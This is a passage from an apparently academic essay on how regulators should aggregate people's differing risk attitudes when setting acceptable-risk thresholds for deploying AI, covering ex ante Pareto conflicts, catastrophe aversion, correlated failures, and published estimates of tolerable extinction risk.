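Deferring to one person's risk attitude leads naturally to the ex ante Pareto principle when a policy affects many people. If a regulator should choose for Ann as Ann would and for Bob as Bob would, and both prefer policy X, it is hard to see how the regulator could defer to them and choose anything else. Cibinel relies on the principle only where people share evidence and probabilities and have rational preferences about their own welfare. The following example meets these conditions.

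Ann is cautious, with r(p) = p², and Bob is bold, with r(p) = √p. Two states of the world are equally likely.

| Policy and person | State 1 | State 2 | Value to that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Ann | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| X, Bob | 10 | 0 | 7.07 |
| Y, Ann | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Y, Bob | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Ann values an even chance of 10 at 0.25·10 = 2.5, so she prefers the certain 4 she gets under X. Bob values the same chance at 0.707·10 = 7.07, so he prefers X, which gives him that chance, to a certain 6. Both prefer X, so by ex ante Pareto the regulator should choose it.

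But Y turns out better in both states. In state 1, the two people's payoffs are 10 and 4 under X, and 10 and 6 under Y. In state 2, they are 0 and 4 under X, and 0 and 6 under Y. Utilitarians would choose Y, and so would people who give priority to the worse off, as long as they don't care who gets which payoff. The regulator can either impose Y on two people who both prefer X, or choose X knowing that society will be worse off in either state.

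Ann would swap an even chance of 10 for any certain amount above 2.5, while Bob would keep the gamble unless he could have more than 7.07. Any two certain amounts between those figures therefore produce the same conflict, provided that Bob's is the larger. More generally, whenever two people value the same gamble differently, there is a pair of policies like X and Y. The difference can be small, and it can arise even between two expected-utility maximisers if one is more cautious about welfare than the other.

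The philosopher Simon Blessenohl proved a general result of this kind in 2020. In the version that Cibinel gives, no way of ranking policies can meet all of these conditions if reasonable people may differ about risk and any combination of outcomes is possible:

- it follows unanimous preferences;
- it never favours a policy unless that policy gives a better outcome in at least one state;
- when outcomes are certain, it ignores who gets which level of welfare.

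Ann and Bob's conflict comes from their disagreement about risk, whereas the similar conflict in Nebel's case of Cat and Dan came from giving extra weight to the worse off. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* notes that Blessenohl's conflicts arise even where the standard arguments for overriding unanimous preferences don't apply.

A regulator will face the dilemma when an AI system helps some people and harms others, depending on how events turn out. It doesn't arise in the basic deployment example, where everyone gets 100 or everyone gets 0. If one option leaves everybody better off in every state, everybody prefers it, however cautious or bold they are. When people benefit equally and would share any catastrophe, the regulator has the simpler problem that some people want the system and others don't.

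### One attitude for everyone

The philosophers Ittay Nissan-Rozen and Jonathan Fiat conclude from conflicts like Ann and Bob's that a regulator should at least sometimes apply a single risk attitude to everyone. They want to keep ex ante Pareto and a fairly modest condition that rules out an option if another is certain to bring both a higher total and a more equal distribution. They argue that a regulator can respect both principles only by using one attitude, which must be either risk-neutral or risk-averse. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* summarises their unpublished 2021 manuscript.

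A small change to policy Y shows why different risk attitudes cause a problem. Suppose Y gives Ann either 10 or 1, and gives Bob 4.5 for certain. Both still prefer X, but Y now has a higher total and a smaller gap between them in either state. If the regulator treats both as risk-neutral, Y is worth 5.5 to Ann and 4.5 to Bob, while X is worth 4 to Ann and 5 to Bob. On these values Y is better for Ann and X is better for Bob, so ex ante Pareto doesn't favor either policy and the regulator may choose Y.

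A shared liking for risk would not work. Two people with r(p) = √p would each value an even chance of 10 at 7.07, so both would prefer a coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing to a certain 6 each, even though 6 each has a higher total and is equally divided.

Mogensen uses the Allais choices described earlier to show how even a shared cautious attitude can fail if it follows Buchak's rule. Suppose that Ann and Carla both have r(p) = p², and a draw from 100 tickets determines what they get. Each gets a utility of 1 from one million dollars and 2 from five million.

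| Policy | Tickets 1–89 (Ann, Carla) | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | Value to Ann | Value to Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.9901 | 0.0121 |
| F | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.02 |

Both women prefer F, yet on every ticket E and F give the same two amounts, sometimes with the recipients swapped. If E also gave an extra 0.001 to the worse-off woman, it would have a higher total and a smaller gap than F on every ticket, and both women would still prefer F. A single attitude of the diminishing-returns kind avoids this problem, as does risk neutrality. So a regulator persuaded by Nissan-Rozen and Fiat should probably not combine their conclusion with Buchak's rule.

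The argument also doesn't settle how cautious the single attitude should be, and it removes the conflict by disregarding what Ann and Bob want. Nissan-Rozen and Fiat acknowledge that a duty to defer to people's risk attitudes could undermine the argument when those attitudes are known. The argument is more persuasive when they are unknown, because a regulator who has to assign attitudes anyway has little reason to assign different ones to different people.

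### Keeping deference

A defender of deference can keep ex ante Pareto by changing what counts as a better outcome. Cibinel examines two ways of doing this. One is the *Risk-Priority View*, on which the regulator adjusts each person's welfare by a function that reflects their attitude to risk, then adds up the results. Suppose that raising Ann from 0 to 10 counts as much as raising Bob from 0 to 10. If Ann is an expected-utility maximiser who prefers a certain 4 to an even chance of 10, then 4 must count for more than half of that improvement for her. If Bob is also an expected-utility maximiser, but as bold as Ann is cautious, 6 counts for less than half for him. X therefore gives the better outcome in both states, which removes the conflict.

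This view causes problems even in choices that involve no risk. In one of Cibinel's illustrations, 10 units of welfare count as 10 for a risk-neutral person but only 8 for a risk-averse one, while 2 units count as 2 for the risk-neutral person and 3 for the risk-averse one. A regulator with 10 units to give away would therefore choose the risk-neutral person, but with 2 units she would choose the risk-averse one. It is hard to see why risk attitudes should affect a choice that involves no risk. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2021) describes a related impossibility: no standard can be rational, respect individual preferences and also leave risk attitudes out of riskless comparisons. This is especially awkward for a regulator who doesn't know people's risk attitudes, since she might be unable to compare outcomes even when they are certain.

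Cibinel's other option is the *Unanimity Rule*, which ranks outcomes by whether everyone preferred the policy that led to them. If both Ann and Bob preferred policy X to policy Y, any outcome of X ranks above any outcome of Y. The rule respects autonomy, but its rankings don't depend on how people fare. If everyone accepted a small risk from an AI system and the catastrophe happened, the rule would rank the catastrophe above the safe world they had turned down. It also gives no ranking when people disagree, which they usually will about AI. Cibinel proves that any theory that keeps both ex ante Pareto and the link between good policies and good outcomes has a version of one of these two problems.

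In an earlier article, *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), Cibinel proposed a different way out of Blessenohl's dilemma, based on the complaints people could make about a decision. Richard Pettigrew is less worried about overriding unanimous preferences. He points out that even a regulator who maximises expected total welfare will sometimes override them if people disagree about the probabilities.

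Pettigrew's point matters for AI because people disagree so much about its dangers. An investor might support a system because she expects it to replace most workers, while a worker supports it because he expects it to replace almost none. At least one of them is badly mistaken about its effect on jobs. The regulator may also be unable to take everyone's preferences into account. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers people with sufficiently diverse preferences who each regard some set of probabilities as the most plausible. If no probability belongs to everyone's set, a planner who obeys the Pareto principle has to exclude somebody's preferences. This could easily happen if optimists take only risks of 1% to 2% seriously and pessimists only risks of 5% to 20%.

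### Justifying a gamble to each person

One could also choose X and accept that it leads to worse outcomes. Contractualists, who hold that moral rules must be justifiable to each person, have a reason to do this. *Ex ante* contractualists, including Aaron James and Johann Frick, think a regulator must justify to each person the gamble they face before anyone knows the outcome. X passes this test because Ann and Bob each prefer their own gamble under X.

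*Ex post* contractualists look at what actually happens to people and would probably choose Y. Suppose we measure a complaint by how much better off someone would have been under the other policy. The largest complaint against X is 6 in either state, from Ann in state 1 and Bob in state 2, while the largest complaint against Y is 4.

Mogensen thinks Buchak's reasons for respecting risk attitudes support the ex ante view. If the regulator has to be able to justify her choice to Ann and Carla, she should choose F, since both want it. But F's outcomes are no better than E's, so to choose it she must care about something besides outcomes. Mogensen therefore thinks this kind of deference is incompatible with consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes matters morally.

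Pettigrew disagrees. He would combine everyone's risk functions into a collective one, giving more weight to cautious people, and apply it to society's total welfare. He argues that the regulator has to justify her choice of risk function to people, but may settle the probabilities and the value of outcomes on other grounds. Mogensen replies that this would be a poor answer to Ann and Carla. E and F have the same total welfare on every ticket, so they score the same under any risk function, and a regulator who picks E has not really taken account of Ann's and Carla's risk functions.

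Mogensen seems right on this point, but the disagreement doesn't affect the basic deployment example, because when everyone has the same stakes and gets the same outcome, averaging people's risk functions gives the same result as averaging the values they put on deployment.

Disagreement about risk is the more serious difficulty for ex ante contractualists. If each person may veto any gamble that doesn't suit her own attitude to risk, the most cautious person decides for everyone. Tobey Scharding argues that honouring every individual's attitude would be unworkable, and so proposes the average attitude as the test. This compromise is practical, but it gives up much of what made contractualism attractive. A regulator who exposed a cautious person to a 5% risk of losing everything would justify it to her on the grounds that people are, on average, less cautious than she is.

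### Choosing one threshold

To compare the possible rules, suppose that 20% of people are bold, with r(p) = √p, 35% are risk-neutral, and 45% are cautious, with r(p) = p³. In the deployment example, the bold group would accept a risk of up to 19%, the neutral group up to 10%, and the cautious group up to 3.5%. The table gives the threshold under each rule, and what it would be if 6% of the population moved from the neutral group to the cautious one.

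| Rule | Threshold | Threshold after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10% | 3.5% |
| Average of people's limits | 8.9% | 8.5% |
| Average of people's risk functions | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| Average giving cautious people more weight | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Most cautious reasonable person, on Buchak's limit | 4% | 4% |
| Unanimity | 3.5% | 3.5% |

A *majority* would accept a risk of up to 10%, because the bold and neutral groups together make up 55% of the population. A vote is easy to understand, but the small shift cuts the threshold by almost two-thirds. A vote also ignores how strongly people feel. At a risk of 9%, the majority would deploy, even though deployment is worth 14.6 points less than holding back to a cautious person, and only 5.4 points more to a bold person and 1 point more to a neutral one.

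*Scharding's average* depends on everyone's attitude and changes gradually, but there are several ways to calculate it. Averaging people's limits gives 8.9%, while averaging their risk functions gives 5.8%. Averaging risk functions is closer to averaging attitudes, since a person's limit also depends on the values in the example. A regulator who surveyed people's limits and took the mean would set the threshold about 50% higher than if she had averaged risk functions, without noticing that she had chosen between methods. Pettigrew's proposal to give cautious people more weight lowers the threshold further, to the 4.8% in the table if each neutral person is counted twice and each cautious person three times. Those weights are only an illustration.

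Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. A cautious person who would accept a 3.5% risk can pull the average down by saying she would accept none, and a bold person can pull it up by overstating the risk he would accept. Neither gains by exaggerating in a yes-or-no vote on a particular system.

Buchak's Risk Principle suggests using the *most cautious reasonable person* as the standard. Her five-to-one limit gives a threshold of 4%, whatever the mix of attitudes. But the 45% of the public with r(p) = p³ give the worse half of the possibilities seven times as much weight as the better half, which exceeds her limit. The regulator would have to either tell them that their caution is unreasonable or widen the limit to include them and use 3.5%.

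*Unanimity* also gives 3.5%, but only because nobody in the example is more cautious than that. A single person who refused any risk would reduce the threshold to zero. Unanimity also favours the default. At a risk of 5%, a majority wants the system and a large minority doesn't, so neither deploying it nor holding it back has unanimous support. The cautious minority gets its way only because holding the system back doesn't require anyone's approval.

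Averaging people's risk functions seems the most sensible of these rules for a regulator who wants to count everyone's attitude, perhaps with extra weight for cautious people. If she thinks she owes each person an individual justification, she should use the most cautious reasonable attitude instead. In this population, the two rules differ by less than two percentage points. The majority rule and the average of limits allow much more risk, and both are hard to defend to the people who would bear that risk unwillingly.

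### Mixing systems until everyone accepts

Giving everyone a veto may work when the group is small and the developer has several options. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies decisions that need approval from every stakeholder, such as a safety team, a compliance group and the people a system affects. The developer may randomise, for instance by sending 90% of requests to a powerful but risky model and 10% to a more robust one. Each stakeholder has a minimum standard and answers only yes or no to a proposed mixture.

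In one of their examples, three stakeholders rate three systems from 0 to 1.

| Stakeholder | System A | System B | System C | Minimum | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Somebody rejects each system on its own. A mixture of 25% A, 60% B and 15% C satisfies everyone.

The developer doesn't see these ratings, so an algorithm has to find the mixture by asking questions. It proposes a mixture and asks the stakeholders in turn whether they accept it. When one says no, the algorithm combines a system she accepts with one she rejects, and varies the proportions until her answer changes. After doing this for enough pairs, it can identify every mixture she would accept. It then proposes a new mixture acceptable to everyone whose requirements it has learned, and repeats these steps until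 all the stakeholders agree or no possible mixture is left.

Sometimes no mixture is acceptable to everyone. If one stakeholder insists on at least 60% of system A and another on at least 60% of system B, no mixture can satisfy both. Choo and colleagues consider this result useful because the developer then knows to add safeguards or build a safer option rather than keep looking for a compromise.

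With many stakeholders and few systems, a randomised version of the algorithm needs to learn the full requirements of only a small fraction of stakeholders on average. But in the worst case, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders, so the method suits a dozen review teams better than the population of a country. Finding the mixture that the most people would accept is harder still. Choo and colleagues show that it is NP-hard even if the developer knows everyone's ratings, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

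The method also assumes that stakeholders maximise expected utility. If a stakeholder accepts two options, the algorithm infers that she accepts any mixture of them. This is false for the person with r(p) = p² who values both holding back and a 5.1% risk at exactly 90. If 90 is her minimum, she accepts either option but rejects a coin toss between them, which is worth only 87.7 to her.

Randomising may not help when a catastrophe would affect everyone. It works in the example because the stakeholders object to different systems. Suppose instead that the only choices are to release a system with a 5% risk or to hold it back, and that some people refuse any option they consider worse than holding it back. Someone with r(p) = p³ will reject every mixture that includes any chance of release. Sending only some requests to the dangerous model doesn't protect her either if a single failure could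 harm everyone.

### People who might never exist

All these rules need a fixed list of people whose attitudes the regulator can combine, so they too face Mogensen's objection that a gamble has no defined value for someone who may never be born. The problem arises even without a risk of extinction, because a new technology that changes how people live, work and meet will also change which children they have.

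Mogensen considers several ways to avoid this problem. One is to assign non-existence a welfare of zero, as some philosophers do. Mogensen finds this as hard to believe as the idea that logic has a temperature.

Even if the zero is legitimate, combining it with caution has the strange result that the more cautious a regulator is on behalf of possible people, the less their lives count. Any particular future person is extremely unlikely to be born. Suppose that her chance is one in a million and that her life would be good. A risk-neutral regulator multiplies the value of that life by one in a million, but a regulator who uses r(p) = p² multiplies it by one in a trillion.

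The regulator could instead consider each possible population separately. She works out how good the gamble is for each person in that population, assuming that they exist, and adds up the results. She then applies the risk function again to the uncertainty about which population will exist. With a fixed population, this is the same as adding up the risk-weighted value of the gamble to each person. But Mogensen gives a counterexample, which he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson, in which three states are equally likely and everyone has r(p) = p².

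| Policy | Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Dina | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| G | Emil | not born | 0 | 10 |
| G | Farah | 0 | 0 | not born |
| H | Dina | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| H | Emil | not born | 0 | 10 |
| H | Farah | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only difference is that under H, Farah is born in state 3 and has a life worth living. Nobody is worse off, so H shouldn't rank below G.

Under G, each state has a different population, with total welfare of 4, 10 and 10. The risk-weighted value is 4 + (2/3)²·6 = 6.67. Under H, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so the regulator has to evaluate them together. Given that population, Dina and Emil each face an even chance of 10, worth 2.5, and Farah faces an even chance of 1, worth 0.25. These sum to 5.25, so the value of H is 4 + (2/3)²·1.25 = 4.56. Adding a good life lowers the policy's value from 6.67 to 4.56 because the method counts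 Dina's and Emil's risks twice when the two states have the same population, and only once when they don't.

Some rules handle changing populations without trouble, but they leave out individual attitudes to risk. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) derive one such rule from relatively weak assumptions in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*. It ranks policies by the expected total welfare of everyone who ever lives, so it is risk-neutral about that total. A regulator could instead apply a cautious risk function to the total, as Pettigrew does, but such a rule can't explain why she should choose F for Ann and Carla.

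Mogensen concludes that no known principle both respects people's risk attitudes when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it isn't. Such a principle may still exist, but until someone finds one, a regulator can't justify an extinction risk threshold of 4% instead of 10% by arguing that future people might be cautious.

She can still consult the attitudes of people alive now, who exist whatever she decides. She can also count future generations by assigning a larger loss to extinction. If she values extinction at −900 to include them, the risk-neutral threshold falls from 10% to 1%. Using the average risk function of the population above would lower it further, to about 0.6%. In this example, counting future people lowers the threshold far more than accounting for the risk attitudes of everyone now alive.

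## Many small independent harms and one shared catastrophe

A regulator with a fixed attitude to risk can reach opposite verdicts on a system depending on whether she evaluates one use or all its uses together. Suppose each use has an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1, so that it gains 1 on average. If the regulator has r(p) = p², one use is worth −1 + 0.25·4 = 0 to her, and she has no reason to allow it. But 100 independent uses together are worth about 89 to her, compared with an expected total of 100.

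### How repetition makes a cautious person nearly neutral

With r(p) = p², the weight on an improvement is its probability squared, which is also the chance that two independent draws of the gamble would both reach the improved level. The weighted improvements therefore add up to the expected value of the lower of two draws. For one use, the lower draw is 3 only if both draws are 3, which has a 25% chance. Otherwise it is −1, so its average is 0.

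The total for a batch of 100 uses averages 100 points, with a standard deviation of 20. If we ran the whole batch twice and kept the lower total, it would average 20/√π, or about 11 points, below 100.

| Independent uses | Expected total | Value with r(p) = p² | Value per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 89 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,887 | 0.989 |
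| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 998,872 | 0.999 |

The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of uses, but the typical deviation from it grows only with the square root of that number. So a person who wouldn't pay anything for a single use is almost risk-neutral toward a million uses taken together.

### Designers and users

This matters for AI systems because one design decision can settle millions of choices that people used to make separately. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whom such a system should act for when it takes risks, and calls this the moral proxy problem. The system could act for the user, or for the person who would otherwise have made the choice, in which case it should treat each choice as that person would. Or it could act for the designer or regulator, who sees all the choices at once.

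In one of Thoma's cases, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a designer who must decide 100 such cases in advance can save 100 people for certain or 150 on average, and because the second policy has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, insisting on the certain rescues looks unreasonably cautious.

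The number of repetitions needed before a designer prefers the gamble depends on how much better the gamble is. Thoma also considers a 34% chance of saving three people, which saves 1.02 lives on average. Across 100 cases, a designer with r(p) = p² would still prefer the certain rescues, and would switch to the gambles only after about 1,600.

Thoma's other case is a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Over 100,000 such choices, staying kills 300 people on average. Changing kills 200 on average, and the chance that it kills more than 250 is only about 0.7%. Thoma thinks many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. Buchak's rule doesn't easily explain that choice. At such small probabilities, a risk function of the form p^k multiplies both risks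 by nearly the same factor, so a driver would stay only if k were above about 480, far beyond any reasonable caution. Drivers who stay may see little difference between 0.1% and 0.3%, or feel that two deaths in one crash are more than twice as bad as one.

Thoma considers several possible solutions. Designers could let users choose their own risk settings, which would respect reasonable disagreement, but a fleet of cautious cars would almost certainly kill more people. Users might agree to a common setting if it benefited all of them, as it might if cars coordinated to avoid traffic jams. But coordination doesn't help here, because other cars' actions don't change a car's options or probabilities. Designers and users could share responsibility for the results, but somebody would still have to decide which risk attitude to program. It also seems unfair to blame designers for the extra deaths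 from a cautious fleet, or users for a bold rescue that saves nobody.

She leaves the problem open because siding with the designer also has drawbacks. It gives companies or governments control over choices that individuals used to make, and it subjects users to decisions they would have rejected. Standard AI design already tends to favour the designer's side, since systems are meant to maximise the expected value of their objective.

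The conflict is smaller than it looks if we ask the people at risk instead of the driver or coordinator. If everyone is equally likely to be any of the accident victims, the policy that saves more people on average gives each person a better chance of survival. Even a very cautious person would prefer that, so the case for the designer's policy doesn't depend on the law of large numbers.

The case is different when each person faces a gamble she would refuse. Suppose a medical system offers 100 patients one treatment each, with an even chance of gaining 2.9 or losing 1, and everyone has r(p) = p². Each patient values her treatment at slightly less than zero, but a designer with the same attitude who looks only at the total values the programme at about 84. Having 100 treatments makes the total predictable, but each patient still faces a single gamble. Going ahead would override the patients'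 unanimous preference and so violate ex ante Pareto. A single patient offered all 100 treatments would want them, because she would benefit from the averaging herself.

### When failures happen together

The designer's argument requires the uses to be independent, as Thoma stipulates. Copies of one AI model have the same weaknesses, so they may fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a hidden flaw makes every use lose 1, and that otherwise the uses are independent, each with an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1. A million uses then have an expected total of 900,000, but they are worth only about 804,000 to someone with r(p) = p². Adding more uses won't close this gap, because the flaw would affect all of them. If instead all the uses won or lost together, with even odds, the million uses would be worth 0 to her, the same as a single use with those odds.

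A shared catastrophe is the limiting case. If releasing a model carries a 5% risk of ruining everyone, humanity gets one outcome even if the model is run a billion times, so the risk doesn't average out across uses. A designer who considers all the uses together therefore has no special reason to be risk-neutral about the catastrophe, and someone with r(p) = p² still has a break-even of 5.1% in the deployment example.

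A regulator also cannot average over successive releases, because their risks accumulate. A rescue centre that loses one gamble can save three people the next day, but if a release causes a catastrophe that ends the series, there will be no later successes to make up for it.

### Two deployments with equal expected deaths

Consider two systems that each put 10 million people at a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. With the first, the deaths are independent, and about 100 people die. With the second, there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that all 10 million die, and otherwise nobody does. Both systems kill 100 people on average, and each person's risk is the same under either, so a person behind the veil of ignorance treats them as the same gamble.

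Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions with the same expected number of deaths. A catastrophe-averse regulator therefore prefers many small independent harms to one shared catastrophe with the same expected deaths. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral between them because it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed value per life.

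Neither preference seems right in every setting. The US president and vice-president fly separately, which nearly doubles the chance of losing at least one of them but makes losing both very unlikely. The economist Thomas Schelling thought a family of four should instead fly together. If one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which, doing so leaves each person's risk unchanged and nearly eliminates the chance that some of them will have to mourn the others.

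Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues for catastrophe aversion using three environmental problems, each of which kills 200 people on average. The first kills 200 for certain, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. He would address the third before the others, because losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population at the time, would be far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200. A country that lost that many people might not be able to feed or govern the survivors.

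This is a good reason to fear mass death, but it concerns the size of the loss, so a regulator can include it in the value she assigns to the catastrophe. She has a separate reason if she is also risk-avoidant about the total number of deaths. With r(p) = p², she would treat the scattered deaths as equivalent to about 106 certain deaths and the small chance of mass death as equivalent to 200. At Buchak's limit of reasonable caution, the second figure rises to about 260. If she includes the wider damage to society in the values, this caution multiplies the weight of a rare catastrophe by at most about 2.6.

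Some safety regulators go much further. Rheinberger and Treich describe limits that several European countries set on how often accidents of each size may happen. If the line on the regulator's chart has a slope of 2, accidents that kill at least 1,000 people must be 100 times rarer than those that kill at least 100, so the permitted number of expected deaths shrinks as accidents get larger. Rheinberger and Treich object that such criteria have little theoretical foundation.

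### Does the public share this aversion?

The surveys that Rheinberger and Treich review suggest that most people don't consider one catastrophe worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. In a survey about the London Underground, 67% of respondents thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse. In another, more than 70% of several hundred students preferred reducing single-death accidents to reducing accidents that killed 300 people, even though reducing the large ones would have saved more lives.

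Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, found the opposite. They asked whether it would be better to lose one unidentified person out of 100 for certain, or to expose all 100 to independent 1-in-100 risks of death. Of 118 respondents, 100 chose the certain loss, which rules out more than one death. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 respondents preferred the independent risks.

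These studies are weak evidence about AI. Most of them concern fewer than 1,000 people, and the answers change with the wording. People generally choose a gamble when outcomes are described as deaths and the safe option when they are described as lives saved. Respondents may also not grasp how much worse a very large number of deaths is. If so, their answers don't show that catastrophes deserve no extra weight. One study of nuclear accidents did find catastrophe aversion, perhaps because people dread nuclear accidents more than road accidents.

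People's caution about a risk may also depend on whether they share it. Manghi and Di Cagno (2026), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, asked people what they would pay to remove a small chance of a large financial loss. Participants offered less when the loss would fall on a group than on them alone, although the probability and their own loss were the same. The losses were hypothetical, but the result suggests that people's caution about risks to their own lives or savings could overstate their caution about a shared risk.

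### Fairness against catastrophe aversion

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that avoiding catastrophes can conflict with sharing risk fairly. Suppose two people face independent risks of death that add up to 20%. If one of them bears the whole 20%, they can never both die. If each bears 10%, there is a 1% chance that both die, and the chance that neither dies rises from 80% to 81%. The fairer division leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged but makes the actual number more variable. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Keeney proved that anyone who always prefers the more equal division must be risk-prone about the number of deaths.

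In an experiment that Rheinberger and Treich describe, participants had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or give northerners a 5% risk and southerners 15%. Ten people would die on average either way, and 52 of the 53 participants chose equal risks. That option is slightly more catastrophic, because the variance in the number of deaths is 9 instead of 8.75, but the participants were surely thinking about fairness.

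This conflict is not a reason for a regulator to prefer a shared catastrophe. Keeney assumed that individual risks are independent, and Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that this limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes. In the two deployments above, everyone already faces the same risk, and making the deaths less correlated would reduce the chance of mass death without shifting risk from one person to another.

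A regulator who cares about how people actually fare faces a different conflict. In *Evaluating risky prospects*, Bovens (2014) imagines a policy analyst deciding which unsafe food to regulate first. Each food threatens three people and causes one death on average. Living is worth 1 and dying 0. Bovens measures each concern by averaging the square roots of the relevant values and squaring the result, which gives low values extra weight. The table applies his method.

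| Main concern | All three die or none does | One random person dies | One known person dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding catastrophes | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Avoiding unequal outcomes | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Avoiding unequal risks | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Reducing each person's risk | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

A utilitarian assigns 0.67 to all three hazards. The same mild aversion makes the shared hazard the worst if the analyst applies it to the possible totals, and the best if applied to the inequality between survivors and victims. Bovens thinks avoiding catastrophe may matter most if the harm is death, while avoiding inequality may matter most if the harm is a ruinous medical bill.

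Fleurbaey favors equality even when the harm is death. For each possible outcome, he asks what level of welfare would be equally good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels by probability. Suppose two people each face a 50% risk of death, life is worth 100, and death is worth 0. Using square roots again, an outcome in which one person dies is only as good as both having 25. A hazard that is certain to kill exactly one of them is therefore worth 25. Independent risks are worth 37.5, and a hazard that kills both or neither is worth 50. Fleurbaey would give the certain death the highest priority for prevention and the shared hazard, which also has the best chance of killing nobody, the lowest.

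He suspects that catastrophe avoidance appeals to people only because they worry that a disaster for one generation will endanger the next. He sees no reason for extra caution if the calculation already includes future people. When a risk would leave all members of a society equally well or badly off, he thinks the society should follow their shared assessment of it.

Fleurbaey's argument seems right as an objection to counting the same loss twice, once in the value assigned to extinction and again as extra caution. But it doesn't require risk neutrality towards the catastrophe. He assumes that expected utility correctly measures each person's interests. If people are risk-avoidant, following their shared assessment means setting a threshold that reflects their caution. He objects only to lowering the threshold further just because everyone would die together.

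### The number of people and the frequency of choice

Zhou's (2026) Princeton thesis, *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, turns some of these distinctions into a scheme for policymakers. Zhou looks at medical uses of AI and argues that decision-makers should defer to patients whose risk attitudes they know. When the attitudes are unknown, the right approach depends on how many people the decision affects and how often similar decisions arise. For infrequent decisions that affect few people, the decision-maker may use any reasonable risk attitude, a position that *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* calls permissive. For infrequent decisions that affect many people, the decision-maker should avoid risk. For frequent decisions, the decision-maker must maximise expected utility.

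Releasing a frontier AI model fits more than one of these categories. Users may ask it millions of medical questions, and if its mistakes are mostly independent, Zhou's rule for frequent decisions applies to them. Release decisions are much rarer and affect almost everyone, so the rule for infrequent decisions about many people applies to the risk of catastrophe. A regulator therefore has to classify each harm separately.

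Frequency is also an imperfect guide. A developer that releases a new model every month makes frequent decisions, but it can't average out a catastrophe that would end the series, and successive models may share a flaw. A single decision to release a medical chatbot, on the other hand, may have a million nearly independent effects. Better questions are how many independent outcomes the decision-maker will get and whether later gains could make up for an early loss.

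The earlier caution about patients also applies to Zhou's rule for frequent decisions, because a treatment decision may be routine for a health service but happen only once in a patient's life. Zhou's preference for deference solves this problem when doctors can ask patients about their attitudes to risk. For a shared catastrophe, a regulator who asks people still has to deal with their disagreement, and a requirement to avoid risk doesn't settle how much risk she should avoid.

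In the deployment example, the regulator can treat the scattered harms as a nearly certain loss and apply her caution to the catastrophe. If independent errors reduce the value of a successful deployment from 100 to 98, the break-even risk of catastrophe falls from 10% to 8.2% for a risk-neutral regulator, and from 5.1% to 4.2% for one with r(p) = p². If the errors fall heavily on a few people, she may want to subtract more than the average harm.

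## Published calculations of acceptable risk from advanced AI

Two published calculations replace the deployment example's invented values with estimates of how much richer people could become, how much longer they could live, and what a year of life is worth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gets break-even probabilities of human extinction as low as 1.9%, while Bostrom gets 97%. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much AI could benefit people, and surprisingly little from different levels of caution.

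### A planner who can choose faster growth

Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone and maximises expected utility. In a year when a person consumes c, she gets

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1.

This is the formula for constant relative risk aversion with an added constant, ū. Death counts as 0, and ū makes life worth more than that. Jones sets ū using a typical US value for a year of life, about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. If we measure consumption in multiples of today's average, a year of life today is worth 6, whatever γ is.

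In the first version of the model, the planner chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less to gain from further growth. The planner should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10 here. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), she stops after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33%. With γ = 2, she stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk is 4%. With γ = 3, she stops after 2.4 years at a total risk of 2%.

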